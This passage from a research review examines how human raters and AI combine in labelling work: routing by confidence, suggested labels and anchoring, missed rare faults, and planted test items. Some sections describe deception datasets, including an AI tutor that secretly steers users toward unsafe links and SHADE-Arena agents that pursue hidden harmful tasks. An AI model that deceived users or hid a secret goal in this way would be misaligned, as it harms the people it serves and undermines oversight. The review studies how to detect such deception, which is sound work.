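| What the experienced raters saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
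| No help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing still helped, since all four figures are above the AI's 87.7%. But with the fullest display, the gain was less than half of what routing to unaided raters had achieved. Developers often employ the same raters for months, so an experiment with newcomers may overstate how much a display will help experienced raters. An assistant that helped at first could also later do harm without anyone noticing.

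### A wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether these gains extend beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine datasets, including factual questions, reading comprehension of long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science questions, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, which answered each item 20 times and reported its confidence. The 420 human raters came from Prolific and worked without the study's AI assistants. They could use other AI tools to search for information, so their answers may not be fully independent of AI.

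The researchers left out one dataset because the AI scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing thresholds and tested the result on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing method was right on 69.3%, or about four more items than the AI alone.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. A router that picked the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI gave one would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy. The methods tested achieved less than a twentieth of this possible gain over the AI alone, and they used the AI's answer for at least 93% of items.

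The study was too small to tell whether even the 0.4-point gain was real. Xu and colleagues estimate that its statistical power, the chance of detecting a true gain of that size, was 5.4%. A standard test gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from zero. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they would need 1,500 items to detect a gain four times larger, like the one in Jain and colleagues' study.

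### Confidence without information

Routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which is different from being well calibrated. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every item. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, but a developer can't use it to choose which items to send to people.

A common measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the full range of tasks, the best of Xu and colleagues' confidence measures scored about 0.81. On the deception transcripts, all 39 ways they tried of calculating confidence scored about 0.5. Rescaling the numbers cannot fix this, because it doesn't reveal which confident answers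 are wrong.

People could have contributed more on some of these tasks. In one dataset, an AI tutor secretly tries to make a user do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link. The human majority was right on 83.3% of these transcripts and the AI on 81.7%, a difference of one item out of 60, but their mistakes were almost entirely different. People detected social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats such as disguised links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing items by type of threat instead of by confidence, but they found this pattern by reading a few disagreements and did not test it on new items.

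Another of the deception datasets, SHADE-Arena, may have flawed reference labels. It contains transcripts of AI agents that had a secret harmful task alongside their official one. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed the secret task. If the agent tried and failed, a rater who noticed the attempt and labelled the transcript deceptive would be marked wrong. Some apparent human or AI errors may therefore be sensible judgements.

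### Two suggested answers and divided questions

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. The results come from 122 test items, so the figures for individual datasets are very uncertain.

The first assistant showed its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from items the AI answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI answered wrongly, people's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

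Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, partly because raters adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues used the stricter test of whether raters did worse than they would have unaided. By that test, the two suggestions did no measurable harm. They mainly helped raters reach answers the AI already had, which adds little to a system that could have used those answers directly.

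The second assistant split each question into smaller parts, about nine on average. It answered the parts it was confident about, asked the rater for help with the rest, and combined the results into a final answer. This is a practical version of the idea behind iterated amplification.

Dividing the question seemed to help when the parts were separate facts that a person could look up. On one set of 20 factual questions, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided raters and 30% for the AI. Dividing also appeared to help with questions about long stories, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%. But the assistant sent people almost none of the parts of those questions, and the AI working alone also scored 62.5%, so the improvement may only reflect the AI doing most of the task.

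With this method, all 17 final answers on the deception items were wrong, even though the AI alone got most of these items right. The paper's summary reports this as a gain of "+0pp", but the appendix shows that accuracy was 0%. In one transcript, a tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The assistant divided the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Raters could not correct the mistake because the assistant had removed the question they were supposed to judge. Across all 122 items, dividing the questions lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 35.2% to 29.5%.

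### A larger study with closely matched people and AI

One possible reason for the disappointing results is that the AI was 19 points more accurate than the human majority, which left people little to add. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reduced this gap in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by choosing datasets on which AI models still made many mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, lies by chatbots, biased answers and cultural knowledge.

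The human majority was right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet, the main AI model, on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so choosing whichever was right on each item would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People's errors also correlated less with each model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). A human rater should therefore be a better check on an AI than a second AI of similar ability, at least if the rater works alone.

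The practical methods still failed to use this advantage. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even when they picked the routing rule that had worked best on the test items each time, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, though some combinations gained accuracy.

They also tested assistants similar to those in Xu and colleagues' study. One showed up to three possible answers in random order, without confidence scores, and the other divided the task into parts. The table shows how often the human majority was right when the AI model was wrong, which is close to a catch rate:

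| Assistant and model | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers, Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task, Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items that the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the three answers and to 64.5% with the divided task. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would have missed that people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

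Showing raters several answers did not stop them from choosing a plausible wrong one. When the assistant's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one on a dataset of chatbot lies, and 16% on one about emotional understanding. Raters did not know which answer the assistant ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer, or the reasoning that came with it, probably seemed more convincing.

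Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the study's design. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign comparable raters to each condition, so they warn that the assistance may not explain all of the differences. On two datasets, the assistants also lacked web search, which the comparison models had. The three-answer assistant lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points on one of these datasets. The results also depended heavily on the task, since both assistants improved accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias.

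### Why routing worked better for fact-checking

The studies had very different results from routing:

| Study | AI alone | Human majority | Change from routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points on average |

Rishub Jain helped to lead all three studies, so a difference in outlook between research groups is unlikely to explain their differing results. The size of the AI's advantage over people explains part of the contrast between the first two studies, but it doesn't explain the third result, because people and AI were most closely matched in that study.

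It matters more whether people do better than the AI on the items where it is unsure. In the fact-checking study, they did so by almost 11 points. In Xu and colleagues' study, the human majority scored 35.2% on the items where the AI was least confident, and the AI scored 37.7%. Those items were just as hard for people, so paying a person to answer them doesn't improve accuracy.

The fact-checking study also involved only one task, so a confidence of 62% meant roughly the same thing throughout. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on a mixture of datasets, where the same confidence could mean different things for a question about culture and for a transcript of a lying chatbot. Adjusting the confidence scores made them more accurate overall, but substantial errors remained within individual datasets.

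A yes-or-no task makes corrections easier too. If the AI wrongly calls a sentence accurate, any rater who disagrees is right. On a question with many possible answers, the rater can reject the AI's answer and still give another wrong one. Checking a sentence also mainly takes patience and web searches, while some of Xu and colleagues' questions needed expert knowledge of chemistry or physics that most raters lacked. Specialists might have done better on those questions.

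Unlike the later studies, Jain and colleagues did not set their threshold on separate items, so their 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high. However, the experienced raters in the third wave produced a larger gain at the same threshold.

### From accurate labels to trained models

These three studies measured whether each label was right, but none trained a model on the labels. An accuracy score such as 91.3% counts random and consistent errors alike, though consistent errors are more harmful.

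Routing can also change which errors remain. Before routing, just over half of the AI rater's errors in the fact-checking study were on sentences where it was confident. After routing to raters with evidence, roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were on such sentences (about 125 of 168). An AI rater trained on these labels might become even more confident about the same mistakes, so they would again not be routed to people. Randomly checking the confident items would catch some of these errors but would take extra labour.

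Research on preference labels shows the effects on training more directly, because it uses the mix of human and AI labels to train reward models or language models. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair and trained a reward model on its choices. People then checked a batch of the pairs where the reward model's scores only slightly favoured GPT-4o's choice or favoured the other answer, since a label that doesn't fit the general pattern is more likely to be wrong. The next reward model learned from the human labels, duplicated to give them more weight, and from the AI labels that best fitted the pattern. The researchers repeated this process several times.

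On one dataset of chatbot answers, having humans label 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, having them label 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Choosing the same number of pairs at random produced much less improvement. Per human label, the targeted method gained about 16 times as much accuracy on the first dataset and five times as much on the second.

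Without any human labels, the same process raised accuracy on the chatbot dataset only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five repetitions. Accuracy reached 87.7% when people corrected some labels in each repetition. The reward model could find labels that did not fit the pattern, but detecting that the pattern itself was wrong required outside information.

These accuracies are surprisingly high. If two raters agree on only 73% of comparisons, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, a perfect model could predict only about 84% of an individual rater's choices. The human labels in this experiment must have been more consistent than InstructGPT's. With noisier labels, a small number of corrections would probably help less, especially when each one counts several times in training.

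Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. On the chatbot dataset, the new model's answers beat those of the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% after training on human labels alone and 49.2% after training on AI labels alone. The researchers think their method did better than fully human labelling because it removed some noisy labels. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged these comparisons, so its preferences may also have affected the results.

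In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI critic picks out suspicious AI labels for people to correct. If people check exactly as many labels as the AI got wrong, the critic misses some of the errors, and models trained on the resulting labels are slightly less accurate. Adding a 10% buffer to the amount of human checking nearly closed this accuracy gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

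The right amount of human checking is hard to express as a fixed percentage. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses 49,635 comparisons of chatbot answers to simulate different ways of dividing a budget between human labels and verdicts from biased AI judges. Its selection method could help much more under one budget than another, even when both had the same ratio of human to AI labels. The total number of human labels therefore matters too, and a rule such as Sutskever's 1% doesn't specify it.

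### Whose preferences people should label

HyPER (Miranda et al., 2025) learns which preference comparisons to send to people and which to AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) also combines human and AI labels, but takes into account whose preferences the AI predicts badly. An AI may predict most users' preferences well and still misrepresent a minority's, so a method based only on average accuracy could leave that minority with poor labels.

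Their method estimates the error in each AI label using the predictions of three other models. Suppose the first AI gives a 90% chance that a certain user prefers answer A. If the other models' estimates also average 90%, the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. If they average 40%, it is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49, so a human label is much more useful. The method then gives extra weight to users whose preferences the AI labels represent poorly, and to any group the developer wants to prioritise.

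When the 20% of comparisons given true labels were chosen by disagreement with other models, the trained language models achieved 75–86% of the improvement from using true labels for every comparison. They achieved only 40–49% when the comparisons were those where the first AI was least certain. This suggests that disagreement with other models can be a better guide to an AI's mistakes than its own confidence, although it would miss mistakes that all the models share. The first AI was small, and the three others were much larger. A developer that already uses its best model to label data may have no stronger ones to consult.

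The gain was smaller than the percentages suggest. Ding and colleagues measured how well the models predicted preferences on a 100-point scale, and the whole gap between AI labels and true labels was probably only a couple of points. The users were also synthetic profiles whose preferences were already in the dataset, so no human rater provided the training labels.

Giving priority to one group of users reduced accuracy for others. Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the users, without giving extra weight to poorly represented users. That group received more than a third of the true labels, and its preferences were represented much more accurately. But average accuracy across all users fell, as did accuracy for the users whom the AI predicted worst.

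## Experiments on suggested labels: time saved, deference and missed faults

A rater can accept a suggested label with one click, but first has to read the item to decide whether the suggestion is right. On many tasks the reading takes most of the time, which limits how much time a suggested label can save.

### Whether suggestions save time

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) timed 410 crowdworkers who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main dataset, the workers read short excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Some had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either in a line of text under the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

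| Suggestions shown | Average time per excerpt |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 seconds |
| GPT-4, already highlighted | 66.2 seconds |
| GPT-4, as text | 78.0 seconds |
| GPT-4, as text marked as coming from AI | 78.8 seconds |
| Llama, as text | 91.1 seconds |

Every group with suggestions was slower than the group without them. Part of the gap comes from an extra question that asked only the assisted workers how helpful and accurate the suggestions were for that excerpt. Schroeder and colleagues did not time this question separately. If it took 12 seconds, workers with highlighted suggestions were otherwise about as fast as those with none, and workers with text suggestions were still slower. On a second dataset, from conversations in Boston, text suggestions from GPT-4 also added about 12 seconds (84.4 against 72.2).

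The assisted workers felt more confident, and most of the assisted groups said they understood the task better. On test questions with widely agreed answers, they did about as well as the unassisted workers.

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics from a list of 20 to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert annotated one transcript alone and another on which GPT-4 had already marked topics. They averaged 96.4 words a minute alone and 225 with GPT-4's suggestions.

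That average leaves out one expert who was interrupted and who was slower with suggestions. Including that expert would cut the average gain from 133.5% to about 64%. With suggestions, the other three went from 110 to 130 words a minute, from 92 to 215, and from 87 to 330. Each expert also worked on different transcripts with and without suggestions, so some of the variation may come from the documents. The suggestions probably did save time, but four people are too few to show how much.

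Without help, the crowdworkers and the experts worked at a similar pace, roughly 100 words a minute. But the experts had drawn up the topic list themselves and did not have to rate the suggestions. The crowdworkers were new to their list, so a suggested theme may have given them more to read and think about.

Suggestions also saved time in some research that predates today's language models. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, cite a 2014 experiment by Yimam and colleagues in which suggestions significantly reduced the time experts needed to mark parts of speech in Amharic and names in German. Both tasks involve many small decisions, most of which an expert can confirm at a glance. Savings seem less likely when reading or looking things up takes most of the time, as in the fact-checking experiments, where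 every kind of help slowed raters down.

### How closely raters follow suggestions

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues measured its effect by having five workers label each excerpt. They then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested themes a given number of those workers had also chosen:

| Workers who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
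|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions. All five workers agreed most often when the themes were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

Experts followed suggestions too. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 100% is perfect agreement. Agreement rose for all four experts, from an average of 43.9% without suggestions to 71.5% with them. The individual results do not clearly show that the experts saved time by deferring, because the expert who sped up most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, was also the one whose agreement with GPT-4 changed least, from 60% to 62%.

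Suggestions may also affect which categories people think of. In an earlier stage of the same study, the experts drew up the topic list. Two worked without help, proposed 14 and 21 topics, and merged them into a list of 27. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics, proposed 14 and 12, and ended with 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own. After discussing both lists, all four settled on 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended although it came up in only about 6% of the material. With two people in each group, individual differences could explain part of the gap. But a missing category is hard to correct later, because a rater who checks suggested labels from a fixed list may never consider which categories are missing.

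### Higher scores without a better model

Developers often judge a model by comparing its labels with those of human raters. Schroeder and colleagues did this with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions were the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from the change in the human labels. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

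For example, suppose a model and unassisted raters agree on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and the raters also agree with each other on half. The raters are then shown the model's answers, and each accepts them without thought on a random 60% of questions and judges the rest as before. Agreement with the model rises to 80%, which is the 60% plus half of the remaining 40%. Agreement between two raters rises to 68%. Both increases could be mistaken for progress, although the model has not changed and the raters are putting in less thought.

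Agreement between raters is a common measure of label quality, so a developer could easily read this increase as a sign that the assistant is helping. It may also be hard to avoid the problem by using another company's assistant. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unassisted people, so reference labels that GPT-4 has influenced would probably raise Llama's score too.

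None of this proves that the unassisted labels were better. Whether a remark about vaccines counts as "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" is a matter of judgement, and unassisted workers often disagreed about such themes. With 20 themes to consider, they may also have overlooked some that applied, and a suggestion could be a useful reminder. For example, a majority of unassisted workers agreed that people were "basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, compared with 19 when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. The suggestions may have pointed to passages that the workers missed, or GPT-4 may have applied the theme more broadly than they did. Either way, a researcher using the assisted labels would reach a different conclusion about why New Yorkers got vaccinated.

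### Students who rejected many suggestions

The 2021 German study is more encouraging. Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social science students to sort tweets about Covid-19 restrictions into four categories: unrelated, neutral comment, support or opposition. One group worked without suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labelled. For a third group, the researchers retrained the model halfway through on each student's own labels.

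The experts had already labelled 60 of the tweets given to the students. Students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of these, compared with 91% for students given the original model's suggestions and 83% for those given the retrained model's. But the 60 tweets came from the original model's training data, so its suggestions on them were unusually good. Since 97% of them were right, a student who accepted every one would have beaten the group's 91% average. The students in that group must have changed about 6% to 9% of the correct suggestions to wrong labels, depending on how many of the wrong suggestions they corrected. On tweets held out of its training, the model was right only about 68% of the time, so the gain in accuracy would probably be much smaller on new material.

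The students kept about 70% of the suggestions and changed the rest, and these shares barely changed between the first and second rounds. Many of their corrections fixed mistakes that a person can spot easily. One tweet, for example, said that the fashion model Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a trip. The assistant tended to label such tweets as comments on government policy, apparently because of words such as "measures", and students often changed the label to "unrelated".

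An acceptance rate of 70% could reflect either careful judgment or strong anchoring. If about 70% of the suggestions were right, careful students would accept about that many. Strongly anchored students could also accept 70% by rejecting obvious errors and accepting subtle ones. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an unassisted group to label the same new tweets.

There is some evidence that the suggestions passed on useful knowledge. Models trained on the assisted students' labels matched the experts' labels at least as well as a model trained on the unassisted students' labels. The suggestions came from a model that had learned from those same experts, so students who deferred to it were partly deferring to the experts. Anchoring does less harm when the assistant is more accurate than the rater. However, one student spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted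 nearly every suggestion. The researchers could remove those labels only because they had recorded the time spent on each tweet.

### What people catch when the errors are known

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring a catch rate. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a figure attributed to an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made on the same task.

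The share of errors people caught depended heavily on the type of error. They corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The same difficulty also led people to change correct figures. In one table, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules, and only 21% of people accepted it.

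More effort helped only partly. People who took longer over the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer correct suggestions than people who only had to click "incorrect", but they also caught fewer errors, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

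Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more correct figures. This may not justify hiring sceptical raters, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics. If the assistant were right 97% of the time, the harm from their extra false corrections could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra errors they caught.

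The experiment had no unassisted group, so it cannot show whether the suggestions caused people to miss errors they would have avoided alone. Beck, Eckman and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot as evidence that people who correct machine-made labels leave more systematic errors than people who label from scratch. Beck, Lee and colleagues say the same study found no clear bias, so the study does not settle whether suggestions turn scattered mistakes into shared ones.

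### When faults are rare

A rater with a good assistant sees mostly correct work. Research on visual search suggests that this makes faults easier to miss, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

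Experts at work also seem to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these showed cancers, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those 7 were visible. The two settings also differed in other ways, but weaker motivation in the clinic is an unlikely explanation, because a miss there would have mattered.

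Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the evidence people wanted, so selective publication may exaggerate the average, but the direction was very consistent. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

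This shift can be sensible because it also reduces false alarms. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 10,000 labels. A suspicious rater who catches 88% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct labels leaves 12 errors and adds 297 new ones. A more trusting rater who catches 70% and wrongly changes 2% leaves 30 and adds 198. The trusting rater ends up with fewer wrong labels (228 rather than 309) but misses more than twice as many of the assistant's errors, which are more likely to follow a pattern that the next model can learn.

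If most raters miss the same faults, adding more raters does not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

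It is less certain how far these findings apply to people checking text. Like a mammogram, an answer stays on the screen until the rater moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts images that stay visible with the signals in older vigilance research, which soon disappeared. But checking a date is different from searching a picture for a shape. The blood cell task is closer to checking text because each image needs only one judgement, although that judgement is still visual.

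The direction of the effect could even depend on feedback. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every item whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger. But in some sorting tasks without feedback, people stretch a category to include borderline cases as examples of it become rarer. A rater who rarely sees a serious fault and never learns the right answer might similarly start to mark trivial ones. Judging text resembles sorting at least as much as searching, so raters could err in either direction.

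### Trust in a reliable assistant

People may also become complacent, checking an automated system less closely because it has usually been right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on an algorithm after it had performed well, and in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses made more errors. In their own experiment, however, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong had no measurable effect on how people handled the next seven. The German students' acceptance rate was also stable.

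Both tests were short. A person who checks ten tables or labels 200 tweets has little time to form a habit, whereas a professional rater may see thousands of good suggestions before a bad one. Huang and colleagues cite other research in which people checked AI output less carefully under time pressure or mental strain, and relied on it more for harder tasks even where it was less accurate. If raters do the same, they will miss the largest share of errors on the items where the assistant makes the most. To test properly for complacency, researchers would have to follow the same raters for months while the assistant improves.

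### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the suggestion until the rater has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels characteristics that speakers reveal in short texts, such as being vegetarian, did this as a precaution. An expert later reviewed disputed items. On these items, the labels people had originally applied were usually right, but people had often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged. The model had found several of the cases they missed.

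This shows that when the two judgements are kept separate, each can reveal gaps in the other. The results probably understate how well unassisted people do, because the review concentrated on disagreements. No group saw the suggestions first, so the project does not show how much anchoring the precaution prevented. Dietz's similar proposal does not show this either.

Having raters judge before they see the suggestion also gives up most of the time saved, because they do the whole task without help. A rater who then sees the suggestion may still change a good answer to match it. A developer who records both the first and final answers can at least measure how often that happens.

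### Hidden test items

If people miss faults because faults are rare, a developer could make them seem more common. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where security scanners add images of fake weapons to the scans of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students looking for a letter among similar shapes. In the first experiment, 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a target. The researchers scattered 50 test displays among them, each containing a target and followed by feedback. The students then found more of the targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Further tests suggested that the gain came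 from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback.

Students got better only at finding what the tests contained. When they looked for both T and O but every test display contained a T, they got no better at finding O. This could be a serious weakness for raters, because planting wrong dates might help them catch wrong dates but not the rule-based errors that most of Beck, Eckman and colleagues' participants missed. The planted bugs in CriticGPT's training had a similar limit.

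The mix of test items also affects which errors raters make. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a website where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of all the images were tests with known answers, and users saw after each test whether they had been right. When 20% of the test images were cancerous too, users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half the test images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. Raters may therefore learn to expect very few faults if faults are as rare in their quality checks as in their ordinary work.

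Test items can also help to correct labels afterwards. Some users gave a probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the test images to estimate how far these probabilities were off and adjusted them with this formula, where p is the original probability and q the corrected one:

ln(q/(1−q)) = α × ln(p/(1−p)) + β

For example, α = 1 and β = 1 turn a probability of 35% into 59%, which changes the answer from "probably healthy" to "probably cancerous". Even with the unbalanced tests, adjusting each user's answers and then adjusting the average of nine users cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The method works because people were too cautious in a consistent way, but it could not recover a fault that nobody suspected.

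Without these corrections, much of the error in the labels carried over to an image classifier trained on them. The combined yes-or-no labels from the unbalanced tests missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the classifier missed 24% of those in new images.

A developer can use test items to raise the catch rate or to measure it, but these purposes conflict. Raising the rate requires planting errors often, which adds work. Becker and colleagues' tests increased the number of displays by a fifth. Frequent tests also change the behaviour being measured, so a developer who wants to measure the normal catch rate has to plant errors rarely, as Evans and colleagues did.

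Several other remedies have had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which showing people where they had not yet looked, or making them wait before answering, failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes and only one helped: short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. These bursts also increased false alarms. Money may help, depending on what it rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect when some targets were worth more than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues offered a bonus for overall accuracy, which gives a rater little reason to look harder for rare faults.

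### Blind second labels

A developer can also ask a second rater to label the item without seeing the suggestion or the first rater's answer. The closest evidence, again from visual search, is mixed. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search the same images reduced the low-prevalence effect in one study but not in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers caught no more cancers when test cases were inserted than when two people read each case, so a second reader may be at least as useful as planted errors.

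Second labels create many disagreements to settle. Suppose 30 of 1,000 approved labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, and a second rater who cannot see the first label is right 80% of the time, whether or not the first label is correct. The second rater will disagree with 24 of the 30 wrong labels, but also with 194 of the 970 correct ones, so someone has to examine 218 items to find 24 errors. If the second rater tends to make the same mistakes as the first, the disagreements will reveal fewer of the errors.

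Collecting blind labels, made without suggestions, for only a random sample costs much less. Schroeder and colleagues needed only 200 excerpts to show how strongly suggestions had influenced their workers. A developer could collect a blind sample for each new assistant and score models only against those labels. Where the blind and assisted labels differ, an expert who does not know which is which could decide which is better.

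## Training experiments that repeat the loop

Most of the experiments with raters end once the labels are collected. Many other experiments continue over several rounds, but people play little part in most of them.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such loops into five levels. At the first level, people judge every answer. At the second, reusable judges such as reward models apply criteria that people supplied earlier. At the third, rewards need no human evaluation. At the fourth, the system creates its own tasks, and at the fifth, the model, its rewards and its tasks all change together. The levels describe who or what does the work, but not how reliable the result is. The experiments below follow roughly that order. Those with the least human involvement show growing errors most clearly, but they least resemble assisted rating.

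### Raters at every level of a book

The closest thing to a full test of assisted rating is an OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A rater cannot read a novel every time a model summarises one, so the researchers divided the task. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers trained the model on summaries that raters wrote and on raters' comparisons of the model's attempts. Above the lowest level, raters worked from summaries written by a model that had been trained on earlier human judgements.

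People who had read the books then rated the final summaries of 40 popular titles from 2020 on a scale of 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for a human-written summary, and about 15% scored 5. Most scored well below the human average. They contained many of the important events but often read like a list instead of a coherent account.

Wu and colleagues warned that errors at the lower levels compound each time the model combines summaries, and can become large at the top. Training on the whole tree of tasks brought no improvement over training on the lower part alone. They suspected this was partly because errors compounded and partly because the model's changing output kept altering the tasks above.

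Suppose a passage summary names the wrong brother as the heir to a house. A careful rater who compares two chapter summaries based on it sees a consistent story and approves the error, because the evidence is in a part of the book that the rater never opens. The rater might even mark down a summary that named the right brother. A current model would make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3 did, but a rater who reads only summaries would be no better able to notice them.

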